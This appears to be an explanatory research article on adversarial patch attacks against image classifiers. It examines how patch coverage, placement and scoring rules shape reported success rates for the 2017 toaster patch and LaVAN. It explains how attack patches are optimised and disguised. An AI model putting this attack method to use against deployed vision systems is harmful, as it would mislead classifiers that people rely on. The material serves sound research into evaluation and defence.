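# How patch size, placement and image coverage affect adversarial patch attacks on image classifiers

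## What do coverage, placement and success mean in a patch attack?

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has computed to make an image classifier output a wrong label. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability, so it gives one label per image even when the image shows several things. Most work on patches uses a list of 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

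Earlier attacks on classifiers mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead changed a small part of the image by any amount. When they put their best-known patch, a round sticker, on a table beside a banana, a network labelled the scene "toaster".

Measurements of how big an adversarial patch has to be include a single pixel of a very small image, 2% of the pixels, and about 10%. Much of the difference comes from what each attacker had to achieve, where the patch could go and which images counted.

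### How an attacker computes a patch

Patch attacks rest on one operation, which overwrites part of the image:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, δ holds the patch's pixel values, and m, the mask, is a grid the same size as the image, with 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and uses the patch's pixel where it is 1. *LaVAN* (localized and visible adversarial noise; Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) uses this formula for its attack, and defence papers as recent as *CertMask* (2025) use it with other letters. Because the patch completely replaces the pixels beneath it, it can cause a mistake just by hiding part of the picture, which complicates nearly every measurement of these attacks.

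The attacker finds δ with the same method used to train the network, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the patch's pixels instead. In each round, the attacker pastes the current patch into an image, runs the network, and works backwards through it to compute the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each patch pixel's value would bring the output closer to the one the attacker wants. The attacker then adjusts every patch pixel in that direction, leaves the rest of the image unchanged, clips any value outside the valid pixel range, and repeats the process.

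The attacker's goal can vary. Brown and colleagues raised the probability of a chosen label. Karmon and colleagues raised the score of the chosen label and, in the same step, lowered the score of whichever label was ahead. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, chose no target label and only made the network as wrong as possible about the true label.

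All of this requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the network's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker, who cannot read them, can train the patch on other networks and hope that it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues, for example, trained one patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth.

An attacker who optimizes a patch on one photograph, in one spot, gets an image-specific patch. It can be very small, but it is brittle. Karmon and colleagues found that shifting such a patch by a single pixel restored the original label.

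The remedy came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted a 3D-printed turtle that a network would label "rifle" from any side. Their method, expectation over transformation, raises the target label's average probability over a whole range of viewpoints where the older methods used a single view. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program draws new random viewpoints at every gradient step and improves the object for those. Brown and colleagues widened the average to take in the background as well:

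δ* = argmax over δ of E[ log P(target | A(δ, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A takes the patch δ, rotates and rescales it according to t, and pastes it into image x at position l. E is the average over random images, positions, rotations and sizes. Training on this average favors patterns that fool the network against nearly any background, because they are reinforced at most steps. The result is a universal patch, which works on many images it was not trained on. *Code from Adversarial Patch*, the program released by Brown, Mané and colleagues, rotates the patch by up to 22.5 degrees either way during training and draws its diameter from 10% to 100% of the image's width. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) trained each patch on only 20 photographs, then pasted it into 5,000 others.

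An attack is harder when it must work under more conditions. Athalye and colleagues observed that the wider the range of transformations, the larger the change an attacker needs. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, found a related effect with rotation: patches trained over a wide range of angles did better on average but worse at their best angle. Brown and colleagues noted that altering one pixel in a 32×32 image, 0.1% of its area, is enough to fool a network on most images if the attacker tailors the change to each image and accepts any wrong label. A universal patch that must produce one particular label needs far more area.

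### Coverage

Coverage is the percentage of the image's pixels that the patch replaces. Papers often report a different measure, usually the patch's side length in pixels, and the conversion is easy to get wrong because area is proportional to the square of the side length.

| Patch | Image | Share of the side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 299×299 | 14% | 1.97% |
| 50×50 | 224×224 | 22% | 4.98% |
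| 25×25 | 224×224 | 11% | 1.25% |
| 10×10 | 224×224 | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| square, 30% of the side | any | 30% | 9% |

The 10×10 patch in the table covers about 0.2% of a 224×224 image, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) describes a patch of that size as "barely 2%" of the image. A 2% patch would be about 32 pixels square. The error makes the paper's smallest patches look larger, and so less alarming, than they were. The last row comes from Fendley and colleagues, who report that success drops strongly once the patch's edge is shorter than 30% of the image's edge, which corresponds to 9% of the image's area.

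A round patch that covers a share c of a square image has a diameter of 2√(c/π) times the image's width, so a disc with 10% coverage is 36% as wide as the image and one with 50% coverage is 80% as wide. In their caption, Brown and colleagues describe the patch's scale only as a fraction of the image's size, which could mean width or area. Their code uses this formula, so their percentages refer to area.

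Some papers measure patch size relative to the target object instead of the whole image. The default patch in *AdvScene* (2026) has 20% of the object's area, which would be 5% of the image if the object filled a quarter of it and 16% if the object filled four fifths. Converting to image coverage requires knowing how much of the image the object fills.

### Success

Targeted success is the share of test images that, once patched, receive the label the attacker chose. Brown and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the chosen label came first. In their main count, Karmon and colleagues also required the network to give that label a probability of at least 90%. Pintor and colleagues add looser criteria, in which the chosen label need only be among the top five or top ten. On GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet network, the same patches succeeded on 9% of images for first place, 33% for the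 top five and 48% for the top ten.

Untargeted success is how often a patch makes a network give any wrong label to test images it labelled correctly without the patch. Counting all test images would include mistakes the network already makes. In the tests of Pintor and colleagues, for example, a common network, ResNet-18, labelled 70% of the unpatched images correctly, so an attack on it would start with a success rate of 30% before a patch was added.

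The targeted and untargeted rates can differ widely. The patches of Pintor and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another network, MobileNet, from 74% to 54%, but MobileNet gave the attacker's label to fewer than 2% of the images. The targeted rate alone therefore understates the patches' effect.

With random placement, the evaluator draws a position for each image and averages success over the draws, which suits an attacker who cannot control where the camera points. With worst-case placement, an image counts as fooled if the patch succeeds in at least one permitted position. Kimhi and colleagues measured worst-case success by sliding a ready-made patch across each image in steps of two pixels. They also define an intermediate measure, the share of images that the patch fools at more than a fraction q of all positions. At q = 0, this is the worst case.

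"Worst case" also has several meanings. In *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), the attack computes a new patch for every position and succeeds if any of them produces the target label. This attacker is much stronger than one who moves a fixed patch around the image. The attack by Rao and colleagues is somewhere in between. It shifts the patch a few pixels at a time whenever the shift increases the network's error, which finds a good position but not necessarily the best one. Papers on defences with a mathematical guarantee assume the strongest attackers. In *PatchCleanser* (2021), the attacker fully controls one square that can be anywhere in the image. The guarantee has to hold for the worst position, so an average over random positions would not establish it.

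An invented example shows how much the measured success rate depends on these choices. A network correctly labels 80 of 100 photographs. The evaluator pastes one universal patch, which targets "toaster", into each photograph once, at a random position. The network then labels 30 of the 100 "toaster", 18 of them with a probability of at least 90%. Of the 30, 25 are among the 80 it had labelled correctly, and another 15 of the 80 get some other wrong label. The evaluator then tries every position, and for 72 of the 80, at least one position produces a mistake.

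| Rule | Images counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toaster" with at least 90% probability, random position | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| "Toaster" in first place, random position | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Any wrong label, random position | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Any wrong label, worst-case position | 80 | 72 | 90% |

The patch, the network and the photographs are the same in all four rows. The success rate of real attacks also depends on the scoring rule. Karmon and colleagues scored one batch of image-specific attacks by three rules and got 79%, 91% and 98%.

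The adversarial pattern does not account for all of the 50% in the third row, because the network would misclassify some photographs with any object stuck over them. A control patch measures how often this happens. It is the same size but has no adversarial training, and can be noise, a plain colour or an ordinary photograph. If a grey disc in the same positions caused 8 mistakes among the 80, covering pixels would account for 10 of the 50 percentage points.

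Different controls test different things, though. Brown and colleagues used a photograph of a real toaster as a control, which tests whether the computed pattern works better than adding the target object but gives little information about errors caused by covering part of the image. Pintor and colleagues compared their patches with random ones. Outside image classification, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) conditions its success rates on a plain grey control. *AdvScene* reports an "attack gain", the failures that the patch adds to those that difficult views cause without it. Untargeted success rates need such a correction most, because covering pixels with grey often produces a wrong label but hardly ever a specific one such as "toaster".

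### Larger patches have less room to move

Coverage and placement are not independent, because a larger patch has fewer positions where it fits entirely inside the image. Brown and colleagues limit the random shifts in their code so that the disc stays inside the frame. If the disc's diameter is a fraction d of the image's width, its centre can lie only in the middle 1 − d of the width and height. At 10% coverage, that is the middle 64% of each dimension. At 50%, it is the middle 20%, a square that makes up 4% of the image's area.

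A large patch at a "random" position is always near the centre of the image. Once a circular patch covers more than about 27% of the image, it covers the midpoint wherever it is placed within the frame. At 10% coverage, only about a quarter of random positions cover the midpoint. The main object of a photograph is often near the middle, and Karmon and colleagues put their image-specific patches around the corners because those places were least likely to cover it. Under random placement, a larger patch therefore has more room for the adversarial pattern and also tends to hide more of the object, and a curve of success against size alone cannot separate these effects.

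Some studies add placement rules that further reduce the number of possible positions for a patch of a given size. Pintor and colleagues let their 50×50 patch move up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction, although it would fit in the image at up to 87, so it never reaches the outer 19 pixels. Rao and colleagues kept their patches off the central 10×10 pixels to avoid hiding the object. On a 32×32 image, that leaves a border 11 pixels wide, in which an 8×8 patch (6% coverage) has 336 possible positions, an 11×11 patch (12%) has 84, and a 12×12 patch has none.

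## How much of the image did the 2017 adversarial patch need to cover?

The patch needed to cover about 10% of the image to produce the attacker's chosen label on about nine images in ten, if the attacker had trained it on the network under attack. Karmon and colleagues read this figure off a plot by Brown and colleagues, whose text doesn't state the values. For a patch disguised as a harmless pattern, they read about 35%. The other values appear only as plotted lines, so this section gives no numbers for them.

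### The experiment

Brown and colleagues chose "toaster" as the target label and attacked five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared three ways of training a patch against a control.

| Condition | What went into the image | Networks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single network | a patch trained on one network | the same network |
| White-box, ensemble | one patch trained on all five networks | all five, averaged |
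| Black-box | one patch trained on four networks | the fifth |
| Control | a photograph of a real toaster | all five |

For each size, they pasted the patch into 400 randomly chosen test images, at a random position in each.

The notebook that Brown and colleagues released shows how they built the curve. The code stores the patch as a 299×299 square, masks it to a disc, and shrinks and rotates the disc before pasting it. It tests 18 sizes, covering from 1% to 10% of the image in one-point steps, then up to 50% in five-point steps. The table gives the disc's dimensions at five of those sizes. The last column shows the share of the image where the disc's centre can sit if the whole disc has to stay in the frame.

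| Coverage | Diameter as share of image width | Diameter on a 299-pixel image | Area open to the disc's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 34 pixels | 79% |
| 5% | 25% | 75 pixels | 56% |
| 10% | 36% | 107 pixels | 41% |
| 35% | 67% | 200 pixels | 11% |
| 50% | 80% | 239 pixels | 4% |

The program trains each patch at many sizes, drawing the disc's diameter evenly from 10% to 100% of the image's width. As a result, half of the training discs cover more than 24% of the image. A little over a quarter cover 10% or less, and more than a fifth cover more than 50%, which is beyond the largest size on the plot. According to a comment in the code, a very wide range worked well as a default when tried.

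So the curve shows how one general-purpose patch performs as it is enlarged or shrunk. Its pattern has to work at 34 pixels across and also when it nearly fills the frame. An attacker who knew how large the patch would appear could train it for that size alone and would probably need less area. The 10% figure therefore applies to a patch that works at many sizes, and is probably not the smallest area that can fool these networks.

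Later papers using the attack do not always make clear how they measure patch size. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) reports "a patch size of 25%" for its toaster and banana patches without specifying 25% of what. The size setting in the released notebook is a share of the image's width, so a setting of 0.25 produces a disc covering just under 5% of the image. If the 25% refers to area, the patches were about five times as large.

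### How precise the curve is

With 400 images per point, chance alone moves each measured success rate by a few points. If the true rate is p and the evaluator tests n images, about 95% of measurements fall within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For n = 400, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points when p is 90% and about 5 when p is 50%. This barely affects the main result, since a measured 90% would mean a true rate of roughly 87% to 93%, and Karmon and colleagues gave only rounded figures. The error matters more on the steep part of the curve, where independent points near 50% on two plotted lines have to differ by about 7 points before the gap is unlikely to be chance.

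Running the notebook as released will not reproduce the published points. Its function for drawing the curve uses 100 images per size by default, while the paper gives 400. Using 100 doubles the margins of error, to about 6 and 10 points. The notebook also comes with a few stand-in images, because ImageNet's licence kept Brown and colleagues from including the real ones.

This margin accounts only for the choice of images and positions, not for differences between training runs or between "toaster" and other target labels. The target can matter a great deal. UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, from a deep learning course at the University of Amsterdam, repeats a simplified version of the attack on one network, ResNet-34, with five target labels. It uses a separate square patch for each size and varies only the patch's position. At 32×32 pixels, or 2% coverage, the reported success was 43% for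 "lipstick", 49% for "toaster" and 80% for "pineapple". At 64×64 pixels, or 8% coverage, it was between 96% and 99% for all five labels.

Those percentages are almost certainly too high for the stated coverage. The tutorial's code tests each image four times, adding a patch at a new random position each time without removing the earlier ones, so an image can contain four patches by the last test. With all the patches counted, average coverage for the 32×32 patch is closer to 5% than to 2%. The comparison between labels is more trustworthy, because every label had the same advantage. The 36-point spread between the easiest and hardest labels is far larger than the sampling error of the 2017 curve, which Brown and colleagues plotted for one label.

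*Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2019) dealt with this problem by averaging over ten target labels drawn at random. Gittings and colleagues trained a patch for each label on 999 images, one from each of the other ImageNet classes, and pasted it at random positions into 999 test images. Their own method for computing the patch performed much like that of Brown and colleagues on VGG-19 and Inception v3. This suggests that the attack does not depend on "toaster" as the target, but it does not confirm the 10% figure. Gittings and colleagues published their curve only as a plot, and they counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier than producing the target label.

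### The photograph of a toaster

The notebook pastes the control photograph of a toaster with the same disc-shaped mask, sizes and random positions as the patch. Brown and colleagues describe the photograph's performance as relatively poor and their patches as far more effective. The photograph hides just as much of the scene, yet the networks rarely switched to "toaster". This helps to rule out the simple explanations that the patch works by hiding the original object or that any picture of a toaster would work.

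Brown and colleagues explain the difference by how classifiers work. An ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which item is the most prominent, or "salient". A real toaster pasted into a street scene is one small object among many. Training can fill the disc with the features that the networks respond to most strongly as signs of a toaster, so that it outweighs everything else. In the shorter version of their paper, written for a 2017 workshop, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the patch sometimes resembles its target, which fits this explanation. Karmon and colleagues dispute the explanation, citing evidence from their own smaller patches.

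The notebook's control is limited because it is a single picture that nobody optimized, whereas the patch was trained for hundreds of steps. A stronger test would have searched a large collection of toaster photographs for the one that fooled the networks most often. The results of Gittings and colleagues make it less likely that Brown and colleagues just chose a bad photograph. Gittings and colleagues used a photograph of the target object as the control for each of their ten labels, and the patches still did better. They counted any wrong label as a success, so their control also got credit when the photograph caused an error merely by hiding the object.

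### The network the patch had not seen

The black-box patch needed more area than the white-box patches for the same success rate because it had to work on a network it wasn't trained on. Training adjusts the pixels to raise the "toaster" score of the networks in the training set, partly by exploiting quirks that only one of them has. Those quirks don't help on a network outside that set, where only the part of the pattern that most networks classify as a toaster still works. Training on four networks at once reduces this problem, because a pattern that helps on only one of them gets little reinforcement. Enlarging the patch partly compensates for what remains, since it gives the shared part of the pattern more pixels and covers more of the original scene.

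A patch trained on a single network can be much less successful on others. In the tutorial, a 64×64 "pineapple" patch trained on ResNet-34 succeeded 98.7% of the time on that network and 65.3% of the time on DenseNet-121, which has a different design. The code error described above affects both numbers. Gittings and colleagues, who transferred patches from Inception v3 to VGG-19, report that their patches and those of Brown and colleagues performed similarly once the patch covered more than 25% of the image.

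The 2017 black-box test was probably easy, because the notebook leaves VGG19 out of training but includes VGG16 among the four training networks. The two differ mainly in their number of layers, so an attacker who has one already knows a lot about the other. Leaving out ResNet-50, which has no such close relative in the group, would probably have been a harder test, but the notebook does not include that test.

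The notebook trains the black-box patch for 500 rounds on four networks and the ensemble patch for 1,000 rounds on five. With one update per network in each round, that makes 2,000 updates for the black-box patch and 5,000 for the ensemble patch. If the published patches were trained on the same schedule, the black-box patch's shorter training could explain part of the gap between the two curves.

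### The cost of a disguise

Brown and colleagues also trained the patch to resemble a tie-dye pattern and put a peace sign over it, so that a person might take it for a harmless decorative sticker.

The tie-dye part changes what the training rewards. Besides raising the "toaster" probability, the program keeps the patch close to a given picture by minimizing

loss = −log P(toaster) + (α/2) · ‖δ − δ₀‖²

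Here δ is the patch, δ₀ is the tie-dye picture, and ‖δ − δ₀‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. The weight α sets how much the patch's resemblance to the picture matters. At α = 0 this is the ordinary attack, and a very large α would reproduce the tie-dye picture, with no attack. In describing the method, Brown and colleagues instead mention a fixed limit on how much any single pixel may change. The penalty is looser than that limit, because a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay close to the picture.

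The peace sign reduces the number of pixels the attacker controls. In one version in the notebook, the program paints the sign in black over the disc. In the other, it keeps the pattern only inside the shape of the sign and lets the original photograph show through elsewhere. The second version replaces fewer pixels than the disc's area suggests, so if the published curve came from it, the coverage on the horizontal axis is too high.

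According to Karmon and colleagues' readings, the disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to reach a success rate similar to that of an undisguised patch covering about 10%. The disc's diameter grows from 36% of the image's width to 67%, and at that size it covers the middle of the picture wherever it is placed. Brown and colleagues concluded that a disguised patch keeps much of its power to fool the classifier, but this is true only if the attacker can make it much larger. A sticker that fills a third of the photograph is hard to call inconspicuous, whatever its pattern. The 35% figure also applies to only one setting of α, which the paper does not give, and a patch that looked less like tie-dye would presumably have needed less area.

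Brown and colleagues did not consider it essential to disguise the patch. They argued that many systems run without a person checking each image, and that someone who noticed the patch might take it for art.

### "Regardless of the scale or location"

The patch made by Brown and colleagues works at many sizes without retraining, provided it is large enough. They conclude that it fools classifiers "regardless of the scale or location of the patch". Taken literally, the claim about scale contradicts their own curve, in which success rises with coverage and patches below the 10% mark do worse.

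The claim about location is harder to check because the plot averages success over random positions, and Brown and colleagues did not report results by position. A 90% average could mean that the patch failed on one image in ten at every position, or that it always worked near the middle and often failed at the edges. The larger patches also had little room to move within the image, as the last column of the disc table shows.

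The experiment supports the claim that the attacker need not know the patch's position in advance. In the workshop version, Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore put the patch somewhere inconspicuous in the background. Because the test placed patches at random, it did not specifically measure how well they would work there.

Patch size mattered even more in physical tests. In the tabletop photograph, VGG16 labelled the banana "toaster" with 99% confidence, but this was a white-box test because VGG16 was one of the five networks the patch was trained on. Brown and colleagues also tested the printed patch on Demitasse, another company's image-recognition phone app, and fooled it only when the patch took up a significant fraction of the picture. In the caption to their printable sticker, they write that the patch had to be larger for the app than in the tabletop photograph.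 They give no success rate, number of attempts or coverage for the app.

"Adversarial Patch" suggests that the printed patch did worse than in the digital black-box test because it was not optimized for printing. A printer cannot reproduce every color that a screen can, so some of the pattern may be lost on paper. But the printed test also changed several other things, including the network, the camera and the lighting, and one informal trial cannot separate their effects. The app may also have used a different list of labels.

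The curve for digitally pasted patches is a poor guide to how large a printed patch must be. Hingun (2023) reached a similar conclusion for traffic signs in *REAP*, a benchmark that applies digital patches to more than 14,000 photographed signs with realistic geometry and lighting. Success in simpler simulations did not predict how well an attack would work in practice.

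## How did localized visible noise succeed with 2% of the image?

A digital patch can be much smaller than the 2017 sticker if it does not have to work when printed, at different sizes or on unfamiliar networks. Karmon and colleagues showed this with LaVAN, a 42×42-pixel square that covers 1.97% of a 299×299 image. They wanted to find blind spots in a strong classifier and had no plans to print the patch. They used a white-box attack on Inception v3, one of the five networks in the 2017 tests.

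LaVAN refers to both an image-specific attack and a universal patch. Both cover 2% of the image, but their success rates differ, and later papers don't always distinguish them. For example, *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) presents LaVAN as an alternative to a universal patch, although Karmon and colleagues trained universal patches too.

### Training the noise

The attack maximizes the difference between two scores:

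J(δ) = M(target | x') − M(source | x')

Here x' is the patched image, and M(k | x') is the network's raw score for label k, before the final softmax step turns scores into probabilities. The source label is the one the network gave the unpatched image. For a single image, the program increases this difference step by step until the target label reaches a probability of 90% or 10,000 rounds have passed.

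The formula differs slightly from the accompanying description, in which Karmon and colleagues push down the highest-scoring label. This helps if a third label takes the lead halfway through. But taken literally, the rule would stall once the target label leads, because the target is then the highest-scoring label, the two terms cancel, and nothing raises its probability to 90%. A working program has to push down the strongest label other than the target, or keep pushing down the original one.

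Brown and colleagues maximized the logarithm of the target's probability instead. The two objectives are closer than they look. The gradient of the log-probability is

∇ log P(target) = ∇M(target) − Σₖ P(k) ∇M(k)

where the sum runs over all labels. If the target and source labels share nearly all the probability, the right-hand side becomes (1 − P(target)) × (∇M(target) − ∇M(source)). This points the same way as the gradient of J and differs only in size. At a target probability of 90% it is a tenth as large, so the 2017 objective slows down near its goal and LaVAN's does not. Karmon and colleagues report that using raw scores made training converge faster. A faster route in much the same direction is unlikely to explain a patch with a fifth of the area.

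The range of allowed pixel values matters more. An image file stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, and a program rescales these numbers before they reach the network. Karmon and colleagues call their noise "network domain" when it can take any value after rescaling, including values darker than black or brighter than white. Their "image domain" noise stays within the range a file can store. No screen, printer or camera could produce most network-domain noise, so an attacker would have to feed it directly into the network. The 2017 patch stayed within the valid range because the released code clips it.

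### One photograph, one position

Karmon and colleagues tested the image-specific attack on random combinations of a photograph, a target label and a position near one of the corners. The network gave the target label a probability of at least 90% in 79% of cases, ranked it first in 91%, and predicted a label other than the original in 98%. Their pseudocode does not clip the noise, so these figures probably describe noise that could go outside the valid pixel range.

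The number of cases tested is unclear. The paper describes the experiment as 100 combinations, gives the 79% success rate as a share of 110, and counts 75 successes out of 100 when discussing the attack's shortcomings. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because with so few cases the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gap between 75% and 79%.

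The attack's main weakness was that shifting the noise by a single pixel in any direction restored the original label with high confidence. Moving the noise to another photograph also failed unless a border of the surrounding picture, reported as about 25% on each side, moved with it. If that means a quarter of the noise's own width, the transplanted area was about 63×63 pixels, or 4.4% of the image. The optimization had evidently used the pixels around the square too, so the 2% counts only the pixels the attacker changed, not all those the attack relied on.

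Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, help to explain why a shift of one pixel can matter so much. Convolutional networks slide small pattern detectors across the image, but most also subsample, meaning that some layers keep only every second value in each direction. As a result, shifting a pattern can change the response as well as move it. Suppose a detector responds only when a pattern sits exactly at its centre. If the next layer keeps the even positions, the response survives when the pattern is on an even pixel and disappears when it is on an odd one. The subsampling factors of successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor at 60 in each direction for one network they examined, so they expect its output to be exactly unchanged for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

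Azulay and Weiss also measured the effect on ordinary photographs with no patch. When they shrank a photograph and placed it on a larger background, moving it by one pixel changed the network's top label in up to about 30% of cases. With ordinary crops, the rate in their table was 5% to 14%. They did not test Inception v3 or adversarial patches, so the link to LaVAN is an inference. It is plausible because noise optimized for a single position can exploit that position's alignment with the subsampling grid and doesn't have to work anywhere else.

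Naseer and colleagues confirmed that the image-specific attack is strong and sensitive to position. They attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, placing the noise at random along the borders, where it was least likely to hide the main object. The 42×42 square, which covers about 2% of the image, cut the network's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, making about 85% of the previously correct answers wrong. Squares covering about 3% and 4% of the image cut accuracy to 2.8% and 0.8%. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the same 2% square succeeded 88% of the time, close to the 91% that Karmon and colleagues report for the target ranking first.

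Naseer and colleagues describe LaVAN noise as taking any value within the valid pixel range, so their result suggests that an image-specific attack covering 2% of the image doesn't need pixel values outside that range. They also stopped after 1,000 rounds, a tenth of the original limit, which may be why their attack caused errors on 85% of the images the classifier had got right, while the original changed 98% of labels.

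### One patch for many photographs

To make a universal patch, Karmon and colleagues trained on 100 photographs, changing the photograph and the position at each step, much as Brown and colleagues had. They stopped training once the target label had reached 90% probability in 30 consecutive steps. Because the position kept changing, the pattern could not depend on one alignment with the subsampling grid or on one set of neighbouring pixels. The one-pixel problem therefore came from how they had trained the noise, and a 2% patch can avoid it.

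LaVAN trained patches for 14 target labels in each pixel domain and tested each patch on 100 new photographs, giving 1,400 combinations per domain. One test kept the patch in the bottom-right corner. Another moved it across the whole image in steps of two pixels and averaged the results over the positions.

| Noise | Position | Target at 90% or more | Target in first place | Original label lost |
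|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network domain | bottom-right corner | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Network domain | all positions, averaged | 83% | – | 97% |
| Image domain | bottom-right corner | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Keeping the noise within the valid pixel range lowered the rate at which the classifier chose the attacker's target label by about 15 percentage points, to 74.1%. It lowered the rate at which the label changed at all from 100% to 78.9%. When restricted patches changed the label, they nearly always produced the target label. Unrestricted patches more often caused some other mistake, perhaps because extreme input values disturb a network in many ways at once.

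In an early version of the paper, with 20 target labels, Karmon and colleagues wrote that the noise looked like static and did not resemble its target. In the later version, they found fur, eyes, beaks and characteristic shapes of the target in patches from both domains. The early description would have set LaVAN apart from the 2017 patch, which sometimes resembled a toaster. The later finding suggests that training on many photographs leads to similar solutions at both sizes. The sweep averages barely changed between versions, from 82% and 98% to 83% and 97%.

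The sweep was a large experiment for 2018. A 42-pixel square has 258 possible positions along each side of the image. If Karmon and colleagues moved the patch two pixels at a time in both directions, they tested 129 positions in each direction, or 16,641 in all. For 100 photographs and 14 patches, that comes to about 23 million classifications. Kimhi and colleagues ran about 110 million in 2025, roughly five times as many, although they describe their study as roughly two orders of magnitude larger than any earlier study of location. They used 50,000 photographs instead of 100.

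### "None of them over the main object"

Karmon and colleagues claim in their abstract that the noise covers 2% of the pixels, "none of them over the main object", and that it transfers across images and locations. Their tests provide stronger evidence for each of these properties alone than for noise that has both.

The image-specific attack placed its noise in a corner to avoid covering the object. Karmon and colleagues do not report checking each photograph, and in a close-up of a dog or a car the object can easily reach a corner. The noise probably missed the object in most of their images, but that depends on how photographers usually frame a subject.

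The sweep cannot support the claim, because it included positions where the patch covered the object. The share of such positions depends on the object's size. If an object fills a centered square half as wide as the image, a 42-pixel patch touches it at about 55% of all positions. Even if the patch reached 90% confidence at every one of those, it would also have to do so at about 62% of the remaining positions to bring the overall average to 83% of positions. For objects of that size, the patch must therefore have worked at most background positions, though possibly at fewer than 83% of them.

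The corner test is the best evidence of how patches perform on the background. Patches there were much weaker by the strictest measure, reaching 90% confidence in 43% of cases, compared with 83% over all positions. There are at least two plausible reasons. A patch over the object hides evidence for the original label, which makes it easier to produce the target label. Inception v3 also averages its final features over a grid covering the whole picture, and a corner patch influences fewer cells of that grid than a central one. Karmon and colleagues did not separate positions on the object from positions beside it, so their results don't establish how much each reason contributes. Kimhi and colleagues later compared placements directly and found that patches worked better over the object.

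A corner patch still put the target label first in 89% of cases. An attacker who only needs that label to rank first, by any margin, loses little by placing the patch in a corner.

### Easy and hard labels

Success varies widely between labels, which the averages don't show. For the image-domain patches, Karmon and colleagues published a matrix of results with original labels in the rows and target labels in the columns. The baseball patch works against almost every original label, but volcano is a hard target. For a few original labels, such as academic gown, nearly every patch fails.

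Even for one kind of photograph, the choice of target can decide whether the attack works. The 14 patches' scores run from 0.01 to 0.99 for photographs of a turnstile, from 0.07 to 0.99 for starfish, and from 0.27 to 0.99 for wing. One patch scored at least 0.97 in every row from rapeseed to wing, near the end of the alphabetical list, while another never scored above 0.27 in the same rows. Scores vary much more across targets within a row than the averages of these rows do, which run from 0.58 to 0.82. Among these labels, at least, the attacker's choice of target mattered more than what was in the photograph.

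The matrix is less informative about the original labels than its size suggests. With 100 test photographs and 1,000 possible labels, most rows are probably based on only one or two photographs, so the resistance of "academic gown" may be specific to one picture. It is also unclear what the entries measure, because the caption calls them average target scores but the text treats them as success rates. An average score of 0.5 could mean that the patch completely fooled the network half the time or that the network gave the target label a probability of 0.5 every time.

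In an example from the early version of the paper, a volcano patch also worked well on a photograph of a gondola. Wherever it was placed, it reduced the gondola's probability to nearly zero and raised the volcano's by a similar amount. That example seems to use noise without pixel limits, whereas the matrix covers image-domain patches. Some targets may depend on colour values that a real picture cannot contain, but a single photograph is weak evidence for this.

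### Whether the patch is salient

To test Brown and colleagues' idea that a patch succeeds by being more salient than real objects, Karmon and colleagues repaired patched images by changing the pixels step by step until the network stopped giving the target label, or until it gave the original one again. They then added up how much each pixel's gradient had contributed. If the patch were the most salient thing in the image, most of the repair should have happened inside it.

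*LaVAN: Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise* found that the changes that repaired a misclassified image were often not concentrated on the patch. When a patch had turned a sports car into an "iPod" with 98% confidence, the repair mainly changed the front of the car and left the patch almost untouched. For the corner-test images, the paper located the 42×42 window with the most repair activity and checked whether it overlapped the patch. It did so in at most 0.5% of cases for network-domain noise. For image-domain noise, it did so in 0.6% or 0.7% of cases when the window was chosen by its largest single value, and in 5.2% or 5.4% when it was chosen by the sum of its values.

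Karmon and colleagues treat all these figures as very low, but they give no baseline. A randomly placed window would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time. The network-domain figures are far below that, while the 5.2% and 5.4% are about twice as high. Random placement is an imperfect baseline because repairs tend to gather around the object, which is usually near the middle. Still, the evidence against salience is weakest for the patches that could exist as real pictures.

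Jha and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using Integrated Gradients, which tracks the network's output as the image changes gradually from black to the full image and credits each pixel with its share of the change. On Inception v3, most of the pixels with the highest credit lay inside the patch for both LaVAN and the 2017 attack. Blacking out the 0.4% of pixels with the most credit changed the label of 99.2% of the images misclassified because of a LaVAN "baseball" patch. After the same treatment, 67% of unpatched images kept their original label.

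Both results can be correct because the techniques measure different things. The repair gradient shows where a small change would have the most effect, while Integrated Gradients shows which pixels account for the network's current label. If a patch drives the network's internal responses so far that small changes have little effect, the repair gradient inside the patch will be small even though the patch causes the whole error. The masking result is more direct evidence of cause, since removing the pixels removed the error. Brown and colleagues' explanation therefore fits LaVAN better than Karmon and colleagues concluded.

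### Why 2% and 10% do not contradict each other

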